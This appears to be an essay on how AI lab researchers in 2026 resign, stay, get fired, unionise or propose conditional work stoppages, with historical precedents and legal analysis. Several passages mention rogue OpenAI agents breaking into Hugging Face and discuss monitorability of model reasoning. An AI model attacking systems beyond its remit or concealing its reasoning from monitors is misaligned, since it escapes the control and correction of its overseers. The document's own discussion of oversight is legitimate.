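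Testimony about a past event can stay useful for years. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court deciding what happened in July needs witnesses who were there at the time. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni worked on OpenAI's investigation of the break-in, and they could still be good witnesses even though the company has since fired them.

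Former employees can also do work that doesn't depend on secrets. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, has become well known for his forecasts of AI progress. He can learn little about models trained two years later from what he saw there, but other people can check his reasoning and eventually compare his forecasts with what happened.

### Secrets, witnesses and motives

Researchers still have a duty of confidentiality after they leave. Coxon wouldn't give the figures behind Anthropic's investor chart, even after the chart was public. Current employees have the same duty, but they can show evidence to colleagues cleared to see it and press the company to let outsiders see it too.

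Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. METR's report shocked Coxon days before he resigned, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted in the Hindustan Times. In that role, Korbak probably helped outsiders learn more about the rogue agents than he could lawfully have told them after quitting.

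A former employee also depends on other people to confirm what she says. Evan Hubinger could back Coxon's account of opinion inside Anthropic because he still worked there. Balesni has had less confirmation from others. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes his recollection that, in his last week at OpenAI, outside auditors were bargaining with the company for small improvements in their access. He asked his colleagues why this was necessary when Sam Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Those colleagues could confirm the conversation, but doing so would mean criticising their employer.

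Listeners may attribute a former employee's warning to a grievance, especially if the company fired him. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 for an alleged leak, which he disputed. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Anyone who dislikes what he says about OpenAI's security can attribute it to resentment. Coxon's television interviews spread his warning but made it easier to accuse him of wanting attention. Sworn testimony can restore some credibility, because lying under oath is a crime whatever the witness's motives.

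### How officials fare after resigning in protest

The best evidence on what happens to people who quit in protest comes from government. In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck compared twentieth-century officials who publicly criticised their government around the time they resigned with officials who left quietly. Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, gives their figures for how many later returned to office:

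| | Left quietly | Left in protest |
|---|---|---|
| United States: equal or higher post | 20% | 3% |
| United States: any government post | 35.8% | 11.8% |
| Britain: equal or higher post | 41.7% | 45.2% |

The Intercept's *Should Officials Resign When the Government Goes Crazy* (2017) reports that only 34 of the American resignations were protests, so the 3% is one person and the 11.8% is four. Even so, the first gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If each protester had a 20% chance of regaining an equal post, only about one in 200 such samples would have one or none of the 34 doing so.

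Protest may not be what ended these careers, though. Shapiro points out that a protester might not have returned because a different party took power, or because he no longer wanted to. The two groups may also have differed in temperament. Weisband and Franck praised Harold Ickes, who left President Truman's cabinet, and thought he was too old to have had a selfish motive. But Truman said that Ickes used to threaten to resign whenever he didn't get his way, and that he badly wanted to be President.

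British ministers who resign keep their seats in Parliament, which gives them a salary, a platform and a way back. More than half of the British who resigned went public, compared with 8.7% of the Americans. Having less to lose also makes a minister's protest weaker evidence of conviction, since an ambitious minister might resign to advance his career. The mood in Britain is gloomier than these old figures suggest. *Absent resignations*, from the Institute for Government, sums up one discussion among political insiders with the advice to resign only in your thirties, and to expect it to change nothing except your career prospects.

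A researcher who leaves an AI lab can keep studying advanced models at a university, an evaluator or a government institute. Jeffrey Ladish did this at Palisade after leaving Anthropic. It is less clear whether a lab would ever rehire someone who left in protest.

The study measured careers, which are only loosely related to influence. Four State Department officials resigned in 1992 and 1993 because America was doing so little to stop the killing in Bosnia. George Kenney, the first to resign, made the front pages and became an influential voice on the war. But he had already left when his former colleague Jon Western wrote a classified assessment in January 1993 that Serbian forces were running 135 prison camps. Someone leaked it to The New York Times within a day. Kenney later doubted the scale of the killing, and by then his time in the department gave people little reason to trust his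 estimate over others.

When The Intercept interviewed the four in 2017, none regretted resigning, but they generally advised officials who opposed President Trump to stay as long as they could. Kenney thought only a very senior official's resignation would be noticed. His own resignation, which made the front page, is evidence against this, as is Coxon's.

What protesters can tell the public also depends on why they left. Clark (2021) found that officials who resigned on principle under Trump often used moral language and stressed policies and rhetoric they found repugnant. The public could already see most of those policies. *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*, by the watchdog group CREW, counts 72 officials who quit in Trump's second term after superiors asked them to do something they believed was illegal or broke their oath. These officials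 could reveal instructions unknown to outsiders. A lab researcher who can describe a specific order to skip a safety test would tell people more than one who says the AI race is immoral, and her account of that order wouldn't go out of date.

### The case for staying

In an online debate about whether safety-minded people should work at AI labs, a critic of quitting argued that one departure changes almost nothing except to make the lab less cautious, because the replacement will be slightly less able and much less worried about risk. The critic thought that if many such people had left years ago, the rogue agents of 2026 would have appeared about a year later, at labs that disclosed less and did not push for regulation.

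This argument holds even if labs can easily replace the people who leave. Their departure would then slow the labs less, but the labs would still lose their caution. Jasmine Wang of OpenAI guessed in September that the 1,386 people who had by then signed *Pacing the Frontier* were 8–10% of all frontier lab employees. If every signatory left, the labs would lose no more than a tenth of their staff, but probably a much larger share of the people likely to report a problem.

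*Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo, 2020) presents a formal model of the American civil service. In the model, moderates are the most likely to quit when a president imposes policies they dislike. Officials with more extreme views may wait for a president they prefer, so agencies are eventually left with extremists and people who do little work. Labs don't hold elections, so their strongest internal critics have less reason to wait. But if moderates do leave first, a lab loses the people whose later warnings would be most informative, because outsiders can't dismiss them as lifelong opponents.

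People who stay can also affect decisions. Saunders and his colleagues persuaded OpenAI to strengthen its rules on dangerous models, and Korbak pressed it to give METR more access. Resigning might have drawn more publicity to either issue, but neither man could have argued the details from outside the company.

The critic's opponent in the online debate replied that someone who quits can put the same effort into fighting the lab from outside, so we should compare what that effort would achieve inside and outside the lab. Which works better depends on how much chance remains of reforming it. The opponent thought Kokotajlo had done more good by quitting than he could have by staying. This seems plausible, since OpenAI changed its exit terms after he and others refused to accept them, but his example may not apply to someone with less to reveal.

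Researchers who leave and researchers who stay can also support each other. If Hubinger had already left Anthropic, Coxon would have had one fewer colleague to vouch for him, and if Coxon had stayed, far fewer people would have heard what Hubinger thought.

### What staying can do to a researcher

A respected safety researcher lends a lab some of her reputation by working there. She may think she is restraining the lab, while legislators and new recruits conclude from her presence that it is run responsibly. The Star Wars boycotters similarly worried about lending their universities' prestige to the missile shield.

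Safety work can also help a lab go faster. The defender of quitting cited reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Its supporters had presented it as safety research, but the defender thought it had greatly accelerated the race. The critic accepted the example but argued that any technique good enough to make AI safe would also make it more useful, so people who avoided all such work would have no influence.

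An OpenAI researcher in the same debate described a compromise, a personal pledge not to directly improve this method or do several similar kinds of work. The researcher had kept the pledge despite many opportunities to break it. An employee who makes such a pledge keeps her access and her voice, but outsiders learn nothing from her refusal unless she tells them about it.

Pay, friendships and exciting work all give a researcher reasons to believe she should stay. Each compromise may look small, and she can always tell herself that her influence will matter more with the next model. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith knew of this danger when he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in late 2025 and joined Anthropic to help shape the character of its Claude models. In his public account of the decision, he estimated a double-digit percentage chance that the technology such companies were building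 would destroy humanity's future, and he thought none of them had an adequate plan to prevent this. He hoped to do some good at Anthropic, but he worried that working there would affect his thinking and his freedom to speak.

Someone whose judgement has shifted in this way may be the last to notice. Neel Nanda says he would leave Google DeepMind if he stopped believing his work reduced the risk, but only he can judge whether that has happened. A researcher could guard against self-deception by writing down in advance what would make her quit and giving the list to a friend who doesn't work at a lab.

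### OpenAI fires three safety researchers

Korbak, Balesni and Wang had stayed at OpenAI and objected in public. On 10 September 2026, two days after Coxon resigned, Balesni posted that he worked there and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. On 1 October OpenAI said it had parted ways with three people for mishandling sensitive information, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports.

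Much of the researchers' work concerned monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI's staff had read this reasoning to find out how the company's agents came to attack Hugging Face. Newer designs might reason longer but write less down. That summer Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI, helped write a similar one and discussed it with a board member. He says he gave Greenblatt a copy of the second proposal, without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it.

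On 1 September The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's security team suspected Greenblatt of leaking, asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with him to auto-delete. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings and fired them.

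Korbak says managers told him he had dealt with a third party through unsanctioned channels. Wang says managers accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni reply that talking to outside experts was part of Korbak's and Balesni's jobs and that the rules were still changing. Wang had received access to the email account for recruiting and had asked OpenAI to remove that access. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its short-term interests.

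OpenAI's research leaders responded on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said that the investigation had found a serious breach beyond anything in the letter, but did not describe it, and that the company had never fired anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI later referred to a "pattern of misconduct", again without details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

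The two sides agree on little beyond the use of Signal, which OpenAI says it had not approved. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice, but they also make it hard for either side to prove what was said. Greenblatt denies being The Information's source, and METR has since hired him. Wiblin thinks the explanations looked like pretexts because they were weak and OpenAI gave different ones for three people it fired at the same time. However, one investigation can find different violations by different people.

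The public evidence doesn't show who is right, so it doesn't support Scott Alexander's view that the accusations now seem false. In 1944 Joseph Rotblat could refute the file against him because it gave dates. But the three researchers say they never received a written explanation, so they have no detailed charge to answer. Mowshowitz doubts OpenAI's account because of the company's record, but in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* he accepts that it could have legal or ethical reasons for keeping its evidence private.

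### Objecting from within after the firings

The firings can discourage criticism even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. An employee who doesn't know exactly which rule the three broke can't be sure of obeying it, so her safest course is to say less to outsiders. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. He is not a neutral source, but the fear he describes would be understandable.

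Before October, OpenAI's staff seemed to risk little by criticising the company in public. On 11 September Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, and very happy that he could say so. If he expected no punishment, his criticism was little evidence that he meant it. A colleague who posts the same words today takes a greater risk, so her post would be better evidence that she means it. But there will probably be fewer such posts, and the silence of OpenAI's staff now gives outsiders less reason to feel reassured.

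Employees who speak up may also change nothing. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to Altman from 20 House Democrats. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives had reportedly answered that testing needed to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. If this is accurate, the employees objected through the proper channels, and the public heard of the problem only after the damage.

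The Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They also asked him what the three researchers had shared and with whom. They wanted answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not seem to have published any.

Outside assessors could give worried employees another way to be heard. In their letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to honour Altman's promise of employee-like access for independent evaluators, and to set out clearly how staff may work with them. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's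 internal messages. OpenAI says the assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions. But this does little for an employee who wants to report a problem without her managers knowing, because Apollo must contact them first.

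## Coordinated refusal inside AI companies: Project Maven and the proposals of 2026

An AI company can usually fire one critic without much trouble. In 2018, however, several thousand Google employees protested together against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Their protest is the closest precedent for a collective refusal at a frontier lab, and they got most of what they asked for.

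### The protest against Project Maven

In April 2018 about 4,000 Google employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that a dozen people then resigned. Google replied that the Project Maven contract was only a test on unclassified images, as Fortune (2018) reported, and that the software flagged images for people to review.

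On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract. Google would still finish the existing work, which ran until March 2019, according to The Intercept (2018). Bloomberg News' *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018), which quoted a celebratory email from the organisers to the signatories, reported that Greene had also promised not to pursue similar contracts. The Intercept's sources had heard no promise to give up other military AI work. Within days Google published AI principles, pledging not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

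If the protesters hoped to slow military AI by withholding their labour, they failed. Other contractors, most prominently Palantir, took over Google's work for the Pentagon. By March 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70*, the military could use Maven to choose a target, plan an attack and carry it out from a single piece of software. By one estimate, 20 people using it could do targeting work that had once taken a staff of 2,000.

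The protesters objected to helping with war and were not passing on a hidden warning about the technology. Readers who did not share their objection therefore learned little from the letter except how many Google employees held it. Google's managers had to respond because they needed those employees for the company's other products. Maven is therefore much better evidence that scarce staff can bargain with their employer than that a refusal can inform outsiders. It is hard to say what the dozen resignations added, since nearly all the signatories stayed, but managers may have wondered how many more would leave.

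### What became of Google's promise

Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its public principles in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Under the contract, Google's technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who said this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, thought Google would have to remove safety filters that stopped the government from doing something lawful.

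Nearly 600 Google employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and about 1,000 had signed by early May. About 20 directors and vice presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The signatories wanted the company to refuse all classified work. Google told its staff that it "proudly" worked with the military and would continue.

Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, said the staff had less influence this time because layoffs had weakened their position, managers hoped that AI might replace engineers, and Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists that people had used to organise. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues hadn't heard of the deal. Anthropic had refused similar terms, and the Pentagon had ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products, so Google's managers could see what might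 happen if they refused. Other competitors had accepted.

OpenAI's staff had more success with a similar contract. Employees objected, at least one senior employee resigned, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman then apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. The boycott may have worried him more than the staff's dissent did.

Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, spent two months trying to prevent Google's deal and later quit. In Transformer, he criticises senior colleagues who had pledged years earlier not to help build autonomous weapons. He thinks Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave. He guesses from the deal's weak terms that Dean made no such threat, though he can't know what Dean said in private. His complaint shows a risk for anyone designing a new pledge, because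 people who readily sign one may still stay in their jobs when keeping it would require a sacrifice.

### Sofia Liguori's resignation

In February 2026, while still at DeepMind, Liguori helped to arrange a demonstration outside its London office, with banners such as "No AI in the kill chain", HR NEWS reports. Her last day was 20 October, according to Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare*. In her view, talk of rogue models lets executives avoid responsibility for choices they are making now. Andreas Kirsch, who had quit earlier that month, shared her concern about military work and also doubted that Google's oversight was good enough to develop superintelligence safely.

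The two resignations drew attention to a contract clause that outsiders could check, though neither changed the Pentagon contract. The clause, from a confidentiality agreement Kirsch had signed in 2024, barred him from criticising Google for life. He objected to it formally inside the company in September, without result, and published it on 21 October, the day the BBC reported Liguori's resignation. Nine days later an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who left, and by 3 November the company had dropped the lifelong ban for new hires, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Existing contracts stayed as they were, although by December Google was reportedly looking at changing those too.

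### A promise to stop if others do

Under the conditional pledge, proposed online in May 2026, researchers would stop making AI more capable for a set number of months, but only if enough of their peers at the frontier labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek) made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The proposer took the idea partly from biologists who had agreed to halt work on mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. The proposer also worried that the public might underestimate the danger of AI because the people who know the technology best keep working on it.

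Suppose a lab has 400 researchers and the threshold for a stoppage is 100. One researcher would give up $100,000 to take part in a stoppage of that size. If she stops for three months with 99 colleagues, she loses $60,000 in pay, so she comes out $40,000 ahead. If too few join her, the lab fires her and she loses $400,000. She thinks there is a 30% chance that enough will join.

Without a pledge, she has a 30% chance of gaining $40,000 and a 70% chance of losing $400,000, an average loss of $268,000. She would have to be more than 90% sure of her colleagues before it made sense to stop. With the pledge, she stops only if the threshold is reached, so she has the same 30% chance of gaining $40,000 and otherwise loses nothing, and she would sign even if that chance were only 1%.

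This arithmetic assumes she wants to take part herself. A colleague who only wants the stoppage to happen would rather let 100 other people lose their pay. It also assumes signatories keep their word. If 100 people sign and 30 of them stay at work, the other 70 end up in the small stoppage they were trying to avoid. Organisers who expected 30% to back out would need about 143 signatures to get 100 people to stop work.

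Requiring every lab to reach its threshold protects researchers who fear that a rival will race ahead, but it makes a stoppage much less likely. If each of the seven labs independently had a 50% chance of reaching its threshold, the chance of all seven doing so would be less than 1%. In practice, a high total at one lab would encourage people at others to sign, which would improve the odds. Leaving out the two Chinese companies would also improve them, although some Western researchers might then refuse to sign.

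### A published threshold that researchers miss

What outsiders should conclude from a failed pledge depends on how close it came. In this invented example, they again start with a 10% estimate of the chance that the risk is high:

| Signatures out of 400 | Chance if risk is high | Chance if risk is low | Outsider's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 20% | 2% | 53% |
| 60 to 99 | 30% | 8% | 29% |
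| Fewer than 60 | 50% | 90% | 6% |

If outsiders learn only that the researchers missed the threshold, their estimate falls from 10% to about 8%. If they learn that 90 people signed, it should rise to 29%, even though nobody stopped work. Organisers who fear an embarrassing failure therefore have good reason to publish the count, not just whether the pledge took effect.

The proposer would replace the labs' names with letters in the published counts to protect the signatories. An outsider who read that 98 people had signed at "Organisation B" could not tell whether they were most of a small team or a tiny share of a large one. Also publishing the percentage would fix this, but it could identify the lab.

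Signing also carries little risk if nobody expects the pledge to take effect. If the chance of a stoppage is 1%, our researcher's expected loss is only $600 in pay. Like many scientists who boycotted Star Wars money, she faces only a small chance of a loss. As the number of signatures approaches the threshold, signing becomes a more serious commitment and better evidence of alarm, although later signatories may be copying earlier ones.

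### Scott Alexander's case for organising

Alexander wanted researchers to build something more lasting than a single pledge. His November essay for Astral Codex Ten recommends the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which already helps employees organise. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, had announced the group two days after Jacob Coxon resigned. According to The Irish Times, its aims include helping workers to "hold a company to its safety commitments", and Mishkin urged people who stayed in their jobs to ask how they could use their leverage.

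Alexander suggests that organised employees could demand outside evaluators by a fixed date, or information about how a lab divides its computing power. They might also help managers they already trust. A chief executive's promise to be careful is easier to believe when staff have threatened to protest if he breaks it.

He rejects the premise that labs can easily replace their researchers, so his argument is mainly about bargaining power. Some evidence supports it. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that researchers had criticised. Employees also claimed some credit for OpenAI's support of a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI attributed its policies to what it saw in its own technology, and people close to the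 companies told Curi that executives were also adapting to a political backlash. These researchers had influence without stopping work, but they would probably have had much less if labs could easily replace them.

A strike could inform the public even if the lab replaced all the strikers. In the comments on *Do you work at an AI lab?*, an online appeal for researchers to quit, its author recommended a union "precisely because of the media effect". Another commenter liked the idea but feared that a union would put salaries ahead of preventing extinction.

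### Which demands American law protects

The National Labor Relations Act protects private-sector employees who act together for their "mutual aid or protection", even without a recognised union. In 1962 the Supreme Court sided with seven non-union workers whose employer had fired them for walking out of a bitterly cold machine shop. Alexander is therefore right that two employees with a shared workplace complaint can be enough to qualify for this protection.

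The complaint has to concern their interests as employees. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that political advocacy can qualify, but not if its connection to those interests is too weak. Demands for whistleblower protection, more staff on an overworked safety team, or limits on automating the researchers' own jobs would probably pass this test. Alexander also lists outside audits, which seem less certain because they may not affect working conditions. A strike to stop the company from building something that might kill everyone would probably fail because, as Alexander explains, the law is unlikely to treat a danger as a workplace issue if it would harm the workplace no more than anywhere else.

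Alexander doesn't mention that the Act excludes supervisors. A senior researcher who runs a team may have no protection, although the lab and the public would notice her walkout more than a new recruit's. The Act also generally doesn't protect people who come to work but refuse part of their duties, as the conditional pledge allows. He is slightly too pessimistic about replacement. A company can permanently replace people who strike over ordinary working conditions, but it can't fire them for striking, and they have a right to return when suitable jobs open up.

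Legal protection may make a strike less informative. Alexander suggests starting with the fear that AI will automate research jobs, because the law covers that concern and colleagues who don't worry about extinction might join. Outsiders would then have trouble telling whether the strikers were worried about extinction or their jobs. Researchers who want to warn the public about extinction may have to strike over that risk itself, with weaker legal protection.

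### A union at Google DeepMind

The most advanced attempt to organise is in London, where American labour law doesn't apply. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind employees sought union recognition in May 2026 and raised the possibility of refusing work on core products such as Gemini. On 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. They had met company representatives about voluntary recognition, and a union official complained that managers had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides.

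The organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, including technology that lets armies automate killing. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports managers' reply that a union could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. They have a point, because when the committee orders a British employer to recognise a union, the employer has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. The union would have to persuade Google to discuss anything else. It might succeed, since it would be negotiating for 1,000 to 1,200 employees whom Google would struggle to replace.

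### Closing a whole company

Another online proposal is for any one frontier lab to shut down and announce that it did so because nobody knows how to make its technology safe. The proposer accepts that rivals would keep building AI, but asks whether governments could really ignore a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that closed because it feared its own product.

Owners who closed their company would lose far more than an employee who resigned. Anthropic's leaders would be unlikely to give up a company worth over a trillion dollars unless they were sincerely afraid, although they could still be wrong about the danger. A struggling company's closure would be less convincing. One reader of the proposal thought only OpenAI or Anthropic could make the gesture work, because people would assume any smaller lab was making excuses for losing money.

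The usual objection is that the most careful lab would be the one to close, which would end its safety research and leave the field to less careful labs. The proposer suggests that the lab could instead spend its whole budget on safety research and international coordination until the money ran out. Its researchers would stay together and could study existing models. But the lab would gradually lose its inside knowledge of the newest models, as a researcher does after she resigns.

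The decision would belong to directors and shareholders rather than to researchers, and no frontier lab has shown any sign of making it.

### Retaliation and visas

A threshold keeps signatories from stopping work alone, but it doesn't protect them from a manager who sees the list before enough people have signed. Google fired about 28 people after sit-ins over its Israeli cloud contract in 2024, though a campaign group puts the total at about 50. Google said the workers had disrupted its offices, while some of them said they had never gone in. The workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board, but no outcome is publicly known. A former AI engineer has brought a claim against Google in Britain. Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel* reports that Google disputes the engineer's account. Google's workplace policies prohibit retaliation,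 according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*, but after the firings at OpenAI in October, researchers at any lab may want stronger protection than a policy.

Losing a job is worse for someone on a work visa. Someone fired while on an American H-1B visa generally has 60 days to find another employer to sponsor her, change her status or leave the country. Taking part in a strike doesn't by itself end her right to stay, so a union could help her more than a pledge to walk out, provided the law protects the strike. By one estimate, about two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States studied abroad, although some have since become citizens or permanent residents. If half of our 400 researchers hold visas and are afraid to sign, the organisers need 100 signatures from the other 200. If a company closed, all its visa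 holders would face the 60-day deadline at once.

### Antitrust law

OpenAI and Anthropic fear that agreeing to pause could break antitrust law, but American unions are largely exempt from it when they pursue their members' interests as workers and don't conspire with employers. Alexander imagines a pact between the two companies' employees against models that are harder to monitor. He admits that it might be only borderline legal, particularly if it looked like a disguised deal between the chief executives. He would welcome the attempt anyway, because a court case might not end before AGI arrives and would bring good publicity.

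The conditional pledge's legal position is less certain than a union's, because its signatories would act across competing companies over something other than their working conditions. A lab's endorsement would make the pledge look more like a pact between companies. It would also make each signature weaker evidence, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's support did with *Pacing the Frontier*. A company that shuts down alone avoids the legal problem because it has made no agreement with its rivals.

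### Checking who has signed

Someone has to confirm that the people who sign a pledge work where they claim to. If 20 of the 100 signatures are fake, the other 80 people stop work wrongly believing that 100 are taking part. The obvious check is to email each person's work address, but the employer may be able to read the message. The pledge's proposer found no way to verify signers without risk.

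A trusted organisation could keep the list and publish only the totals. Britain's arbitration committee already does something similar when it compares a union's confidential membership list with the employer's list of staff. Checking that signatories had actually stopped would be harder. Their colleagues could tell, but the public would have to trust them, especially if the signatories stayed at the company and described their work as safety research.

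### When AI does the researchers' work

Automation would eventually weaken both bargaining and supply restriction. DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn that they wanted a union before the company could claim that AI had made researchers replaceable. A lab whose agents could keep training the next model during a walkout would have little reason to negotiate.

The researchers' refusal could remain good evidence for longer, because they would still see what the systems did and lose their pay by leaving. But if AI systems also ran the tests and wrote the reports, fewer people would know the risks first-hand, and a lab might employ too few researchers for a walkout to attract notice. A company could still shut itself down, however few people it employed.

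### No stoppage by December 2026

AI researchers do not appear to have carried out a coordinated stoppage at any frontier lab by the beginning of December 2026. There is also no sign that anyone has launched the conditional pledge, which its proposer had said somebody else would have to lead. About 14,000 security guards who work at the Californian offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies, but are employed by outside agencies, did authorise a strike in September (The News International, *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike*, 2026).

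Liguori told Steinhorn that the companies behind Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT could not withstand a strike because their systems need constant maintenance. She added, "I'm not saying we are close to a strike."
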